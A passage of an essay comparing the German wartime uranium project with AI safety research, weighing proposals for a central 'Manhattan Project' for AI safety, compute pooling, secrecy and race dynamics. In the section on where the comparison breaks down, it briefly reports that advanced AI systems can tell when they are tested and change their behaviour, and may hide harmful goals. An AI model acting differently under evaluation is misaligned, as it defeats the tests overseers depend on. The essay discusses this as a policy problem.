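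There is better evidence of a division between AI safety and the overlapping field of AI ethics. *Mind the Gap!* (2025) mapped who writes papers with whom and found that over 80 percent of collaborations were within one of the two fields. If the fields were equal in size and people chose co-authors at random, about half would be. A handful of authors provide most of the links between the fields, and removing even a few of them from the map separates the fields much further.

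## Do the lessons apply to AI safety research?

Like the Uranverein, AI safety research is spread across many groups, and nobody can direct them all. Several writers want a central programme instead. The German case supports part of what they want, mainly wider access to models and better checking of important results. It gives less support for putting the whole field under one authority, because a crash programme needs a clear goal and AI safety research does not have one.

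### Proposals for a central programme

In May 2023 two articles called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety. Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023) proposed a "San Francisco Project" to bring leading researchers together on the technical problem of building safe AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) set out a more detailed proposal, in which the US government would compel the leading AI companies to disclose their plans in confidence and collaborate on safety research. The companies could continue low-risk work, but they would have to accept outside audits of riskier projects and could train the most dangerous models only in secure government data centres. Outside scientists could study the inner workings of large models.

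The plan would cost several billion dollars, compared with 24 billion in today's money for the Manhattan Project. Part of the plan's budget would pay for models far more powerful than companies found it worthwhile to build, so that researchers could see the dangers early. The plan's author concedes that this might produce a superintelligence, but would rather take that risk under controlled conditions. A safety programme of this kind could therefore speed up the development of the systems it is meant to make safe.

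Other proposals would restrict who may build advanced AI. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) compares several such plans, which differ on which models to restrict. Bilge would allow only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory to build models that take more than 10²³ arithmetical operations to train. Miotti and Wasil would set the threshold for their consortium at 10²⁴, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues would use a judgement of risk instead of a number.

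Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, favours a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that many countries fund together. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively argues for a coalition of democracies that includes the United States. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

Two further proposals would leave the work inside the companies. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the government could require companies to spend set shares of their computing power on customers and on safety research, ideally in the open. The think tank IFP proposes danger thresholds for AI systems that do AI research. A company that crossed one would get incentives to move chips and people to other work, such as making automated AI research safer.

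Critics mostly object to the nuclear model. Nolan (2025) reports in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’* that Schmidt and two co-authors warned that a Manhattan Project approach to the AI race could backfire. Chessen and Martell (2025) find the Manhattan Project too narrow and prefer the Apollo programme, which they see as an effort by the whole of society. But both groups were responding to the idea of a national race to build advanced AI, which a US congressional commission had recommended in 2024, not to a programme for making AI safe.

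The German project comes up in this debate mainly as the threat that drove the Allies. Nobody seems to have compared how the Uranverein worked with how AI safety research works, so the lessons that follow are inferences from the history, not positions these authors have argued.

### Would pooling help?

Pooling their materials would have brought the Germans much closer to a critical reactor, because a reactor has to reach a certain size before it works at all. Most AI safety research has no such threshold, so a team with half the computing power can usually still learn something from a smaller experiment.

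The AI Futures Project points out, though, that some research agendas do need large amounts of computing power, either for experiments or for monitoring models in use. Outside groups seldom have that much. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits for work on models that anyone can download. The Foundation for American Innovation estimates that training GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, cost up to $200 million, which is 4,000 times the largest grant.

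Model access and internal records are easier to share than heavy water. Diebner could not use the heavy water that went to Heisenberg, but a company that shares its transcripts still has them, though it loses some secrecy and may run into competition law. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that companies could reduce catastrophic risks by testing models jointly and pooling information and resources, but that fear of American antitrust law may deter them. He surveys reforms that would give such cooperation legal protection. If these reforms worked, AI companies could pool their most useful inputs while giving up less than the German groups would have.

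### Who could move resources?

Nobody in AI safety research has the power that Groves had over the Manhattan Project. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, can redirect its grants but not AI companies' chips. Its *Project Tailwind* invites founders to start new organisations because there are "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns".

The US government may not have the power either. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog objects that no existing statute mentions how companies divide their computing power, so an agency could not simply order them to change it. A writer in the South China Morning Post, discussing the US government's Genesis Mission to speed up science with AI, argues that the state was in charge in the 1940s and hired contractors, but has now become a "tenant" of the technology companies. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026)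 reports that the mission has over 5 billion dollars and 278 projects. It is a large central programme, but its purpose is faster research, not safer AI.

Even a government with the legal power would have to decide what counts as safety research. Gan notes that safety research is hard to distinguish from work on making models more capable, and that genuine safety research can also improve capabilities. A company could meet a quota partly by relabelling work it already does.

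Gan's economic model includes a scenario in which AI development at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, with most of the shift early on, lowers that chance to 51 percent. If the chance starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. These figures depend on assumptions about how well safety research works, so they are not forecasts. More usefully for a government, the model suggests that setting safety research's share of computing power before anyone knows how well the research works has little downside, unless the research also makes AI models more capable.

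The German case also shows that people with the authority to end a division between research groups may not use it. The army and later Gerlach both had the power to end the split between the two pile groups, but neither did.

### Could anyone write the memorandum?

Popp and colleagues think the greatest obstacle to a German bomb programme was the lack of anything like the Frisch–Peierls memorandum. Governments have no such document for AI safety either. The nearest thing may be *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which grew out of a meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries. It lists what researchers want to study, but a minister also needs to know how much research would be enough, what it would cost and how long it would take. Brundage similarly thinks the CERN idea has found little support because nobody has written a detailed plan.

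Frisch and Peierls could be brief because they had a physical quantity to calculate, the critical mass. Nobody can calculate an equivalent figure for the safety of an AI system. But the memorandum was useful even though its figure was badly wrong, because it gave experimenters definite questions to answer. An AI safety memorandum could try to do the same by naming the abilities that would make a model dangerous, the tests that would reveal them, and the safeguards each ability would call for. IFP's thresholds are a step in that direction.

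Governments sometimes act before they have an estimate. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body. Testing could show that a particular model is dangerous, but not how much research governments need to fund.

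### Checking the results that matter

Hanle found the boron in Bothe's graphite within three months, but Bothe apparently never heard about it. A second measurement helps only if the people who rely on the first learn the result.

AI safety researchers have a milder version of this problem, because they cannot look for mistakes in the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

A central programme could make this worse. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, an AI Manhattan Project might need fortress-like data centres, armed guards, and information split between laboratories to protect its secrets. There are good reasons for such precautions. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing their models without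 government help. But the same precautions would keep out people who might notice an error. The Soviet bomb project avoided this problem by giving one authority the results of parallel groups, which helps only if that authority is competent and wants to hear bad news.

### Who owns the industry?

The German project had physicists but very few engineers. For AI safety research, the engineering capacity exists, but it belongs to the companies whose products need checking. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* points out that most of the leading researchers now work for a few commercial laboratories.

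DuPont's engineers saved the first Hanford reactor by designing it with room for extra fuel, which suggests that safety research also needs people who build and run large systems. But DuPont was working for a government that wanted plutonium, and its caution served that aim. A careful engineer at an AI company may have to recommend delaying the product that pays for the safety team. With government data centres, the government would own the machines, but it would still have to recruit many of its experts from the companies.

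### Where the comparison breaks down

The makers of the bomb had a clear goal, and one explosion in July 1945 showed that they had reached it. AI safety has no such test. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that advanced AI systems can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour in response. A system can also learn the right behaviour for many different reasons, some of which might lead to harm in new situations. Experts disagree about whether anyone would notice a system with harmful goals before it was too late to stop it.

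Planning a crash programme is difficult under these conditions. Arthur Compton could set a date for a chain reaction because he would be able to recognise one. A director of AI safety research could set dates for experiments, but not for achieving safety. Researchers at the Singapore meeting had a simpler version of this problem, because they were using non-equivalent definitions of the same terms.

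The two cases also differ politically. Esau warned his colleagues that they could be locked up for talking too much about a bomb, and some of them may have been glad to make slow progress. Most people today are also glad that the German project was slow. The German case can show what slows research down, but whether speed is desirable depends on what the research is for. For AI safety, slowing frontier AI research may be as useful as speeding up safety research. According to Semafor, the AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China agree to pause frontier AI research temporarily.

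The largest practical difference may be that AI now does part of the research. In the 1940s a bigger programme needed more physicists, but a small group with enough computing power can now hand much of its programming to AI. Headcount is therefore a poorer guide to what a field can do, and access to chips is a better one. Separate groups are also less independent than they look, because those that rely on the same model may share its mistakes.

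AI safety researchers could also have less time. In Gan's main scenario, AI goes from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts in 18 months. The Americans needed over 31 months just to get from their first critical pile to a bomb test. *Manhattan project for aligned AI* describes a scenario in which leading scientists accept the danger only when AGI is months or a few years away, and discusses what present research should have ready by then. The German case suggests that this is the right question, because by the time Speer took an interest in the bomb, nobody had done the groundwork for a crash programme.

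### Should the field stay dispersed?

The best argument for keeping many separate groups is that nobody knows which is right. A single German project under Heisenberg might have built only his inferior plate piles, and a single head of AI safety research could make a similar mistake by trusting a test that dangerous models can pass.

Concentrated power is dangerous in itself. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds the nuclear analogy useful insofar as it shows the risk of leaving enormous decisions to one person, whether a president who can launch nuclear weapons or the head of an AI company who can release a model. The consortium that Hausenloy and colleagues want would answer to its member states, but because it would have a worldwide monopoly, no rival could expose its errors.

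A central programme need not choose a single approach, though. An opinion article in the Las Vegas Review-Journal calls for a Manhattan-style initiative to pursue several ambitious lines of alignment research at once. The Manhattan Project similarly backed five ways to make bomb material.

Spreading research across many groups also protects a field only if the groups check one another's work. The Uranverein had 22 institutes, yet none corrected Heisenberg's belief that a reactor would settle at a safe temperature. AI safety groups publish far more than the Uranverein could, and reporting to METR has helped Anthropic find an incident it had missed. But groups that share a funder and depend on the same few companies could all make the same mistake.

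The history therefore suggests something between a single project and the present arrangement, in which independent groups have real access to models and someone compares their results and allocates the next round of funding based on that comparison.

### The race against a bomb that did not exist

Some people draw a different lesson from the German project, which is that the Allies should have been slower to assume they were in a race. An opinion article in Common Dreams uses this point to argue against an AI Manhattan Project. Fear of Germany was the scientists' main motive. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, told Makhijani that they had never worried about a Japanese bomb, but always about Heisenberg and the other Germans. Preston (2017) describes how the Allies, working from fragments of intelligence, wrongly assumed that the German government was trying to build a bomb.

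On 22 June 1942 Compton wrote to Vannevar Bush that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Eighteen days earlier, the German physicists had told Speer that a bomb would take at least three to five years. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, points out that Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany and was assuming that the Germans were equally clever and well informed. The warning also served his aim of speeding up the American programme.

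Two physicists in Britain found better evidence in a library. Popp and colleagues describe how Rudolf Peierls read the German journals during the first years of the war and concluded that "Germany had no crash program". In late 1941 Klaus Fuchs, another refugee physicist, examined a paper by Fritz Houtermans on the energy needed to separate isotopes. Fuchs thought it had little practical value but acknowledged that it could be a "blind" to mislead the Allies. The table shows how opinion changed.

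| Date | Who | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| late 1941 | Fuchs | Houtermans's paper is of little practical use, but may be a blind |
| June 1942 | Compton | German bombs could fall in 1943 |
| August 1942 | Fuchs and Peierls | six months of German papers contain mostly minor matters |
| end of 1943 | British intelligence | the German programme is going nowhere |
| January 1944 | Groves | a German bomb is unlikely, but not ruled out |
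| March 1944 | Oppenheimer | a German paper suggests ignorance, unless it is a deception |
| June 1944 | Stimson, US Secretary of War | there had been a serious race early on |
| November 1944 | Goudsmit | Germany has no bomb and is not likely to get one soon |

The readers of the journals were right about the programme, but the papers were weaker evidence than they seemed. Three months before Houtermans published his harmless article, he had written a secret report that outlined a reactor for making plutonium. The paper that Oppenheimer read in 1944 had apparently existed as a secret report since January 1942, so it showed what its authors had known two years earlier. Groves therefore had some reason to insist that a lack of evidence did not settle the matter.

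The Germans made the opposite mistake. In early 1945 someone in Germany sent a list of questions to a supposed agent in the United States, whom the FBI controlled. According to Wellerstein, the sender asked where the Americans made their heavy water and showed no awareness of the giant graphite reactors at Hanford. The Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov had guessed in 1942 that the Americans were working on a bomb, because they had stopped publishing on fission.

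None of this shows that the Allies were foolish to start. In mid-1942 the two sides were at a similar stage in reactor physics, and a German bomb would have been a catastrophe. But Groves set up his own intelligence group only in late 1943, well over a year after Compton's warning. By the time it was clear that Germany was not close to a bomb, the Allied project had too much momentum to stop, and Rotblat was the only scientist who left Los Alamos for that reason.

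Rendall and colleagues see a similar risk today. They argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that an American attempt to get there first could provoke it to race. Misjudging a rival may also be easier than it was in 1942, because AI systems are harder to count than missiles or aircraft, and tests of what they can do are still imprecise.

Overestimating a rival would also have different consequences in AI. The Allies could race against an imaginary German bomb without making a real one more likely. If Rendall and colleagues are right that a race would encourage countries to cut corners on safety, racing against an imaginary AI programme would make everyone less safe, including the country that won.
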